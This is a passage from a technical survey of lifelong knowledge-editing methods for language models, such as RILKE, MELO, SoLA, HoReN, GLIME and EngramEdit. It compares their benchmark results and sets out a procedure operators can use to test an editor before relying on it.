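After 3,000 ZsRE edits, only about 60% of questions went to the right copy. Wang and colleagues think the edits were so similar that one question could produce high scores in several copies, so they replayed random earlier edits while training each new copy and penalised the copy for scoring above 5 on them. Routing accuracy rose to nearly 88%.

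The final scores are consistent with 60% routing accuracy. With perfect routing, reliability and generalisation averaged about 0.73 after 3,000 edits. If misrouted questions score 0.36, the unedited model's average, the expected overall average is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.58. The measured average was about 0.60, close to the single merged copy's 0.57. The extra copies reduced the crowding, but routing errors cancelled most of the benefit.

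### RILKE: a small module for each edit

RILKE, the editor that Liu and colleagues built, gives every edit a module of its own. The module changes the hidden state *h* at a middle layer (layer 15 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B):

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Ah+b-Rh).$$

The four rows of *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of hidden states. *Rh* gives the components of *h* along those directions, and the module replaces them with *Ah* + *b*. It leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4) and the module changes only the first number, with *A* = (0, 0.5) and *b* = 2, the first number becomes 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 and the result is (4, 4).

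A module for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers contains 32,772 trained numbers, about eight times as many as one of GRACE's replacement vectors. The module's effect also depends on the query, whereas GRACE inserts the same vector every time.

Training makes each module tolerate rephrasing without seeing any rephrasings. The idea is that a reworded question produces a hidden state a short distance *e* from the original. RILKE adds random noise *e* to the hidden state and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions:

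$$L=-\log P(y\mid x)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid h)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid h+e)\bigr).$$

The first term trains the module to produce the edit target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the predictions with and without noise are identical and grows as they differ more.

The formula for the module shows what this can achieve. A displacement *e* in the input changes the output by

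$$\Phi(h+e)-\Phi(h)=e-R^{\top}Re+R^{\top}Ae.$$

The module can cancel the displacement along its four directions, but the rest of the displacement reaches the later layers unchanged. Training must therefore find a change that still leads to the target when most of the displacement remains.

The noise helped, but it was not the main source of RILKE's advantage. After 1,000 edits with long answers, RILKE's answers to rephrased questions scored 0.963 with noise and 0.909 without it for similarity in meaning to the targets. GRACE scored 0.521. The similarity score compares sentence vectors from a separate model.

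### RILKE's router and results

For each edit, RILKE stores the last prompt token's hidden state at layer 15 as the key. It finds the key with the highest cosine similarity to the query and applies that edit's module if the similarity exceeds 0.9.

On the long-answer edits, RILKE's ROUGE-L was 1.00 for the edit prompts and 0.88 for rephrasings, well above both GRACE and WISE. MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.2%. Liu and colleagues also compared the three editors after 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B:

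| Editor | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRACE | 0.46 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| RILKE | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

GRACE's reliability here is less than half what Fang and colleagues measured on the same model family, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to GRACE. RILKE's modules almost always produce the answer when the prompt is repeated exactly. Its score drops 28 points on rephrased prompts, probably mostly because of the lookup.

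A test with 15,000 ZsRE edits supports this. The router picked the right edit for only 51% of queries. A retrieval system with an extra ranking step did no better, at 48%, so the task is hard. HoReN also uses cosine similarity but did much better, even with more edits, perhaps because it averages over more of the prompt.

RILKE's routing errors show lexical bias. One edit was for the question "What is Žarko Petan's occupation based on the evidence provided?" RILKE sent the rephrasing "What does the evidence suggest about Žarko Petan's profession?" to the wrong module, one for questions that mention evidence, including a question about where Vera Dua was born.

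The router's threshold may also be too low to exclude questions that resemble an edited one but concern a different subject. In one published example, a question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in fashion had a similarity of 0.98 to its rephrasing and 0.93 to a question about William Watson's achievements in medicine. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.9, so if nobody had edited the model's answer about Watson, a question about him could trigger the edit about Bae. Liu and colleagues present the example as a success because the rephrasing is closer. The router rejected more than 98% of 5,000 MMLU questions, but these had little in common with the edits.

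### MELO and SoLA: low-rank changes to the weights

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds on GRACE's codebook and stores its edits as LoRA modules. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune a model by training few parameters. It freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. The number of columns in *B*, called the rank, sets how many independent directions the change can have.

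Each batch of edits gets its own columns of *B* and rows of *A*, usually two of each, so later batches can't overwrite it. For each query, MELO finds the nearest cluster of keys and, if the query is within the cluster's radius, activates the module of the nearest key in that cluster.

MELO fits long answers much better than GRACE does. On the biographies in GPT2-XL, perplexity on the edit targets was 1.04 for MELO and 7.14 for GRACE. MELO did slightly worse on ordinary web text, with a perplexity of 17.45 against GRACE's 15.84. Batching also makes MELO fast, although an operator has to collect a batch first. On the 60-million-parameter T5, MELO made 2,464 edits per minute, compared with 48 for GRACE.

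The lookup is still the weak point. In *SCAN*, another team, Liu and colleagues, made 1,000 CounterFact edits with each method. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | MELO, generalisation | MELO, locality | GRACE, generalisation | GRACE, locality |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma2-2B | 42.0 | 45.6 | 0.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 64.6 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 59.7 | 48.1 | 1.0 | 99.8 |

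MELO answered far more rephrasings correctly, but it changed the answers to between 35% and 54% of the near misses. In Gemma2-2B, these changed answers outnumbered the correctly answered rephrasings. The modules gave MELO more capacity but did not make its hidden states any better at separating rephrasings from near misses.

SoLA, the reversible editor by Luo and colleagues, separates edits more strictly by training a separate rank-4 LoRA module for each editing task, then freezing the module and its keys. This avoids the moving cluster centres that made MELO retrieve the wrong modules. On the court documents, SoLA's accuracy was 95% on the edit set and 97% on the other documents, compared with 92% and 96% for MELO.

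Larger modules were not always more accurate. Accuracy on the edit set rose from 84% at rank 1 to 95% at rank 4, then fell to 71% at rank 10, a drop Luo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. An operator with long targets therefore can't rely on raising the rank until the module can store them.

SoLA's lookup is extremely strict. It uses the last token's hidden state, as GRACE does, and applies a module only if the query is within 0.01 of a key. GRACE's main setting for ZsRE was 0.5, and even that missed most rephrasings in decoder-only models. Luo and colleagues support their claim of generalisation with a plot in which five T5 questions lie near their rephrasings, but a rephrasing can be near a question and still fall outside the 0.01 limit. They report no separate score for rephrasings.

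### Sharing parameters or finding the right module

In RILKE, sharing a module among similar edits made the answers to rephrased questions slightly worse. Liu and colleagues grouped similar edits, at most 16 to a group, and trained one module for each group. The similarity score on rephrasings fell from 0.963 to 0.901. This suggests that WISE generalises well for some reason other than shared parameters storing facts in a more general form.

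Sharing a module among edits improves the lookup. With one merged copy, WISE only has to detect that some edit applies, and the copied matrix then produces an answer that depends on the question. A system with separate modules must pick one edit out of thousands. RILKE, which groups edits, is between the two. With 15,000 ZsRE edits, its router found the right group for 79% of queries and the right individual edit for 51%.

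Edits that share a module can interfere with each other, and the interference is worst when edits arrive one at a time. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten groups of about 13 long-answer edits each. A shared module trained on a whole group at once had a similarity score of 1.000 on the edit prompts, compared with 0.742 when it learned the same edits one after another. An operator can avoid this drop by keeping the old edits and retraining on the whole group each time a new one arrives, but that adds training time to every edit. Individual RILKE modules already took 58 seconds each to train in these tests.

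Sharing also makes it harder to undo a single edit. With separate modules, an operator can undo one by deleting its key. With WISE, the operator can discard the whole copy to return to the original model, but removing one edit means retraining the other edits.

For 1,000 long-answer edits, Liu and colleagues report 96 MiB for individual RILKE modules, 29 MiB for 306 shared ones and 224 MiB for WISE. At that rate, individual modules would need more storage than WISE's single copy after about 2,300 edits. The RILKE figures appear to leave out the router's keys, because they are exactly proportional to the number of modules, while the router needs a key for every edit even when edits share a module. At four bytes per number, 1,000 keys would add about 16 MiB, more than half the reported size of the shared version.

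## Testing an editor before relying on it

Published scores seldom show how an editor will behave in a particular product, so an operator should test it there first. Six tests, run in this order, expose the main failures:

1. Ask every edit prompt in exactly the wording the editor stored. The lookup should find the right entry, so a wrong answer usually means that the stored vector or module never learned to produce the edit target.
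2. Ask several rephrasings of each edit prompt, preferably written by people who haven't seen the original. These expose missed edits.
3. Ask near misses, including the same question about another subject and a different question about the same subject. These expose misfires.
4. Run a large sample of ordinary queries that have nothing to do with the edits. This measures the misfire rate that most users would experience.
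5. Repeat the in-scope questions with free generation, using the product's own system prompt and chat format. This exposes answers that start well and then go wrong, and lookups that fail when other text precedes the question.
6. Make many more edits, then run everything again. This exposes forgotten edits, and misfires that appear only once the codebook is crowded.

The second test needs several rephrasings per edit to show how the failures are distributed. A generalisation score of 0.75 could mean that every edit fails on a quarter of its rephrasings, or that a quarter of the edits fail on all of theirs. In the first case a user can ask again in other words, but in the second some corrections rarely work outside their original wording. With one rephrasing per edit, as in ZsRE, the two cases look the same.

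With a codebook, the operator can log which entry each query triggers to distinguish lookup failures from bad replacement vectors. Weight editors have no such log, but multiple-choice questions can help show why an edit failed. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, offered four options: the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". After editing with GRACE, the model mostly chose the old answer, as expected if the edits were not being applied. Many unrelated answers would have suggested damage to the model instead.

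The fourth test needs the most queries but little work for each. When the weights are frozen, a query that triggers no entry gets the same answer as before the edits, so the operator only has to count triggers and can stop running the model at the codebook's layer. If 30,000 randomly sampled queries trigger nothing, the misfire rate is probably below one in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of queries). If only 1,000 are tested and none triggers an entry, the rate is probably below three in 1,000.

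### Why locality on ZsRE is easy

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical ZsRE example. The edit question is "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" and the unrelated question is "Who played Desmond Doss's father in Hacksaw Ridge?" Because the two questions share neither a subject nor a topic, an editor could score 1.00 for locality on such pairs and still give Humphrey's university as the answer to a question about his birthplace.

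The rephrasing in this example is "What university did Watts Humphrey take part in?" It keeps the name and most other words, and the only change is a translation error few users would make. Generalisation on ZsRE is therefore weak evidence of how an editor would handle a question someone had worded independently.

The easy locality questions also make a loose threshold seem free. WikiBigEdit's locality questions share subjects and relations with the edits, so the cost is visible there. Fang and colleagues ran HoReN on it with the same threshold and share of tokens that they used on ZsRE. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

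| Edits | HoReN, reliability | HoReN, generalisation | HoReN, locality | AlphaEdit, reliability | AlphaEdit, generalisation | AlphaEdit, locality |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.767 | 0.682 | 0.825 | 0.605 | 0.267 |
| 1,000 | 0.987 | 0.753 | 0.654 | 0.797 | 0.618 | 0.194 |
| 3,000 | 0.986 | 0.754 | 0.631 | 0.799 | 0.651 | 0.169 |

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to the same model, HoReN's generalisation was 0.93 and its locality 0.99. On WikiBigEdit, it beat AlphaEdit on every score, but its edits changed about a third of the answer tokens on related questions. Its generalisation and locality on WikiBigEdit were both far enough below 1 that changing the threshold alone is unlikely to help much.

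HoReN's locality was 0.68 after 500 edits and fell only five more points over the next 2,500, so a crowded codebook is probably a minor cause of the low locality. More likely, many of the locality questions lie close to the edit they resemble. Fang and colleagues blame the prompts, which can mention several entities or a date, so the averaged vector contains much besides the fact. This could also explain the lower generalisation.

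After 1,000 WikiBigEdit edits to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, generalisation was 0.79 for HoReN, 0.54 for REPAIR (an extension of WISE), 0.38 for WISE and 0.07 for GRACE. The comparison leaves out locality, the score on which WikiBigEdit is hardest, so it can't show whether higher generalisation came with lower locality.

### Free-form answers

Short answers are also an easy case for an editor that stores one vector per edit. UnKE is a test set whose targets are passages of several sentences. For each passage, it includes the original question, a rewording, and sub-questions about individual facts. The paper that introduced UnKE also introduced a weight editor with the same name. Fang and colleagues compared that editor with HoReN on LLaMA-3.1-8B using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the target.

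| Question | HoReN, 10 edits | HoReN, 100 edits | HoReN, 500 edits | UnKE editor, 10 edits | UnKE editor, 100 edits | UnKE editor, 500 edits |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.551 | 0.428 | 0.380 | 0.431 | 0.405 | 0.205 |
| Reworded | 0.452 | 0.374 | 0.338 | 0.443 | 0.392 | 0.197 |
| Sub-question | 0.417 | 0.364 | 0.332 | 0.459 | 0.303 | 0.137 |

HoReN leads on all three measures after 500 edits, mainly because the weight editor deteriorates faster. With fewer edits the two editors are closer, and the weight editor is ahead on sub-questions after 10 edits and on rewordings after 100.

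HoReN's score of 0.380 on the original questions is weak for an editor that reproduces short answers almost perfectly. The decline from 0.551 at ten edits is also odd, because HoReN's entries don't overwrite one another. Ten edits are a tiny sample, and the larger runs include other questions, which may explain much of the decline. If they don't, some prompts must be triggering the wrong entries.

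The table has no row for the unedited model, which would score above zero on ROUGE-L just by writing fluent sentences about the right subject. So it isn't clear how much of a score like 0.338 comes from the edit. These results also don't include a locality score. An operator whose edits have long targets would need to measure both locality and the unedited model's ROUGE-L.

### Scoring with the correct answer in view

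Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each part of an answer. In free generation, the model continues from its own output. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time when everything before it is correct. Its average score under teacher forcing is 0.80. If the errors are independent, it generates the whole answer correctly only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. A wrong token also often leads to errors in the tokens after it.

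Teacher forcing also checks only as many tokens as the target contains, so it can't detect when a model gives the right answer and then keeps going. Failing to stop was GRACE's main problem in the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues. Fang and colleagues used free generation, but they too scored only as many tokens as the target contains. HoReN's reliability of 0.99 therefore doesn't rule out nonsense after the answer.

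Jung and colleagues scored several editors both ways, including their own, GLIME. They made 743 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, one after another, and tested the final model. The first row shows the model's scores before any edits.

| Editor | Reliability, teacher forcing | Reliability, free generation | Generalisation, teacher forcing | Generalisation, free generation |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.331 | – | 0.326 | – |
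| GRACE | 0.378 | 0.021 | 0.314 | 0.014 |
| WISE | 0.379 | 0.073 | 0.366 | 0.055 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.882 | 0.538 | 0.820 | 0.451 |
| GLIME | 0.915 | 0.670 | 0.891 | 0.598 |

Under teacher forcing, GRACE scores 0.314 on the rephrasings, slightly below the unedited model, so its edits probably didn't help with them. Without the unedited model's score in the first row, a reader could easily think GRACE had partly succeeded by answering almost a third of the rephrasings.

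Teacher forcing accounts for only part of the gap between the columns. For free generation, Jung and colleagues put each question in the model's official chat format, although the editors had stored bare text. GRACE's lookup is sensitive to added context, so the format alone could have caused most of its failures. An operator who plans to use a chat format should create the keys from prompts in that format.

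The free-generation score is also lenient because it counts an answer as correct if the target appears anywhere in the first 16 tokens. In one published sample, a model edited with WISE answered "Canada Canada Canada Canada Canada" when asked for a film director's citizenship. The target was Canada, so a search for that word would accept the answer. The same model gave the same reply when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty.

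A second language model can catch such cases by judging whether the answer has the right meaning. On MQuAKE, a dataset of facts and of questions that combine them, GLIME's reliability score fell from 0.830 to 0.775 under this stricter test, and its generalisation score fell from 0.800 to 0.746. A second model is worth using for a final check, though an operator should also read a few dozen answers.

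### Averages that hide a failure

After 1,000 ZsRE edits on LLaMA-3-8B, GRACE scored 0.99 for reliability, 0.02 for generalisation and 1.00 for locality. Its edits fail under almost any rewording of the question, yet the ordinary mean of the three scores is 0.67, which could be mistaken for that of a mediocre but usable editor. Any editor with two perfect scores has a mean of at least 0.67, even if its third score is zero.

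The ordinary mean can even put two editors in the wrong order. After 2,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| WISE | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The geometric mean puts WISE well ahead here, which seems right for a product whose users choose their own words.

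The geometric mean can also mislead when a score is near zero. If the other two scores are perfect, an editor with a generalisation score of 0.01 has a geometric mean of 0.22, and one with a score of 0.05 has a geometric mean of 0.37, although both would be useless on rephrased questions. An operator is better off setting a minimum for each score and rejecting any editor that falls below one.

An unedited model can also get a respectable arithmetic mean. Cai and colleagues report that on CounterFact it scores 9.5% for reliability, 11.2% for generalisation and 86.8% on unrelated prompts, for a mean of 35.8%. One form of fine-tuning that changed little had a mean of only 37.0%.

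### Correct answers and unchanged answers

Some papers report specificity instead of locality. Specificity is the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly. It depends heavily on what the model knew before editing, so it means little without the unedited model's score. For example, GLIME's specificity of 0.324 on ZsRE under teacher forcing is low mainly because the unedited model scored only 0.388.

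Specificity, the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, can rise even when an editor changes many of those answers. Cai and colleagues asked LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, the same unrelated questions before and after 2,000 ZsRE edits. With the UnKE weight editor, 11.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 3.0% from right to wrong, so specificity rose by 8.3 points. With EngramEdit, 0.9% went from wrong to right and 5.3% from right to wrong, so specificity fell by 4.3 points.

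The weight editor was more accurate than EngramEdit and made fewer correct answers wrong. But it switched 14% of the answers between right and wrong, compared with 6% for EngramEdit. The gains are hard to attribute to new knowledge, since the edits concerned other facts. The model may have learned from 2,000 short answers to respond in the style that scores well on the test. An operator who has promised that nothing else will change should count every changed answer, including the improvements.

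### Testing again after many edits

An average over all edits can hide the loss of the earliest ones, so Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the first 500 edits separately in *HiEdit*. After 8,000 single ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, HiEdit's reliability and generalisation averaged 81% over all edits but 75% over the first 500. RLEdit, the weight editor that HiEdit builds on, averaged 80% and 71%.

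Jung and colleagues saw a steeper decline with AlphaEdit. After 1,000 MQuAKE edits, AlphaEdit did fairly well on the last 200 but much worse on the first 200. An operator who tested only recent edits would have missed the decline.

For a codebook editor, the operator should repeat the tests on near misses and ordinary queries as edits accumulate, because HoReN's locality score falls as its codebook grows. HoReN still answered 99% of its early edit prompts correctly after 10,000 ZsRE edits, so retesting those prompts would reveal almost nothing. If the editor uses GRACE's splitting rule, the operator should also make the same edits in a different order, because the final radii depend on that order.

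### How the newer editors compare

GLIME, HiEdit and EngramEdit all change parameters in different ways. GLIME fine-tunes a few layers on each new edit, while also training on three earlier edits and on ordinary requests paired with a better and a worse reply. It also blocks changes in directions that earlier edits used. The paired replies help preserve the model's general behaviour. On MQuAKE, leaving them out lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 0.379 to 0.187.

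HiEdit uses an auxiliary network to turn fine-tuning gradients into weight changes. A second network selects which layers to change for each edit. On Llama-3-8B with ZsRE, it selected 6 of 12 candidate layers. Both networks need training beforehand, in this case on a ZsRE split of roughly 20,000 examples.

EngramEdit works only on models with an n-gram memory, a table of learned vectors that the model looks up using the most recent tokens. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, the lookup uses the last two, three and four tokens, and the table holds 31.4 billion of the model's 68.5 billion parameters. EngramEdit prompts the model to write four rewordings of each edit. It then changes the table entries that these wordings use at the end of the subject's name, and penalizes changes to common entries more heavily.

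An entry in this table is used only when its key matches exactly, so a rephrasing that puts different words before the name leads to different entries and can miss the edit. The extra wordings prevent most such misses. On CounterFact, only about 2% of new rephrasings used none of the entries changed for their edit, but they accounted for half of the failures on rephrasings.

The table below gives ZsRE results from each paper. For unrelated questions, the HoReN figure is the share of answers that stayed the same, and the other figures are the shares of correct answers. Brackets show the unedited model's score where the paper gives one.

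| Editor | Model | Edits | Scoring | Reliability | Generalisation | Unrelated questions |
|:---|:---|---:|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| HoReN | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,000 | free generation, matching tokens | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| GLIME | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 743 | free generation, whole target | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| GLIME | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 743 | teacher forcing | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.32 (0.39) |
| HiEdit | Llama-3-8B | 8,000 | accuracy on each target token | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.48 (0.39) |
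| EngramEdit | LongCat-Flash-Lite | 2,000 | teacher forcing | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.38 (0.42) |

Ranking the editors from this table would be a mistake, because the test set-up alone can change a score substantially. Two of the papers tested AlphaEdit on the same model with ZsRE questions. Fang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.98 after 500 edits and 0.97 after 1,000, while Jung and colleagues measured 0.54 after 743, also with free generation. GRACE's scores differ even more, at 0.99 and 0.02. HoReN's lead over GLIME is no larger than these differences, so it could come entirely from the prompts and the scoring.

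Comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons across papers. In Fang and colleagues' tests, HoReN handles rephrasings far better than GRACE and WISE. Jung and colleagues scored edits under both teacher forcing and free generation. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, GLIME beats AlphaEdit on reliability and generalisation under both methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit has slightly higher reliability under teacher forcing, but GLIME is ahead under free generation. None of the papers on GLIME, HiEdit and EngramEdit include results for HoReN, and of the three, only the GLIME paper includes results for GRACE.

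The longest runs also cover less than a reader might assume from the number of edits. HiEdit's run of 20,000 edits used only ZsRE, the dataset that had supplied its training examples. Wang and colleagues report that the model's average score on six general language tasks stayed comparable to the unedited model's. HiEdit did much worse on CounterFact. After 8,000 edits, its reliability was 67% when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, and 32% when each target token had to be the model's top prediction. By the looser criterion, specificity fell from 90% before editing to 46%.

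EngramEdit's run of 5,000 edits covered ZsRE and CounterFact, and reliability and generalisation stayed high on both. After the CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, generalisation was 97.0% and specificity was 85.2%, down from 86.8% before editing. The small drop in specificity is strong evidence that the edits left most answers about closely related subjects unchanged, since CounterFact tests these. However, CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one. HiEdit's scores show how much a stricter criterion can affect the results.

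### Retrieval as a baseline

An operator who can change the prompt can use a simpler method, storing each correction as a sentence and retrieving it when a related question arrives. The HoReN, GLIME, HiEdit and EngramEdit papers don't compare their editors with retrieval. The closest evidence is that retrieval did best in Singh's comparison on ripple effects, and that LightEdit, which filters the edits it retrieves, did well on CounterFact, where HoReN has no published scores.

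The operator can compare the editor with a retrieval system by running the same six tests on both, using the same corrections. For the near misses, the operator should count changed answers in both systems rather than wrong lookups. A codebook misfire inserts a vector trained to produce one particular answer, whereas the model may ignore a wrongly retrieved sentence.

It also helps to test questions that the edit affects indirectly, such as the profession of a person's new sibling, because retrieval handles these better than stored vectors do. If users ask many such questions, that advantage could matter more than a few points of generalisation. Computing overhead is worth comparing too, since retrieval lengthens the prompt and a codebook slows every query in current implementations. Retrieval also works when the operator can reach the model only through an interface that doesn't expose its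 hidden states.
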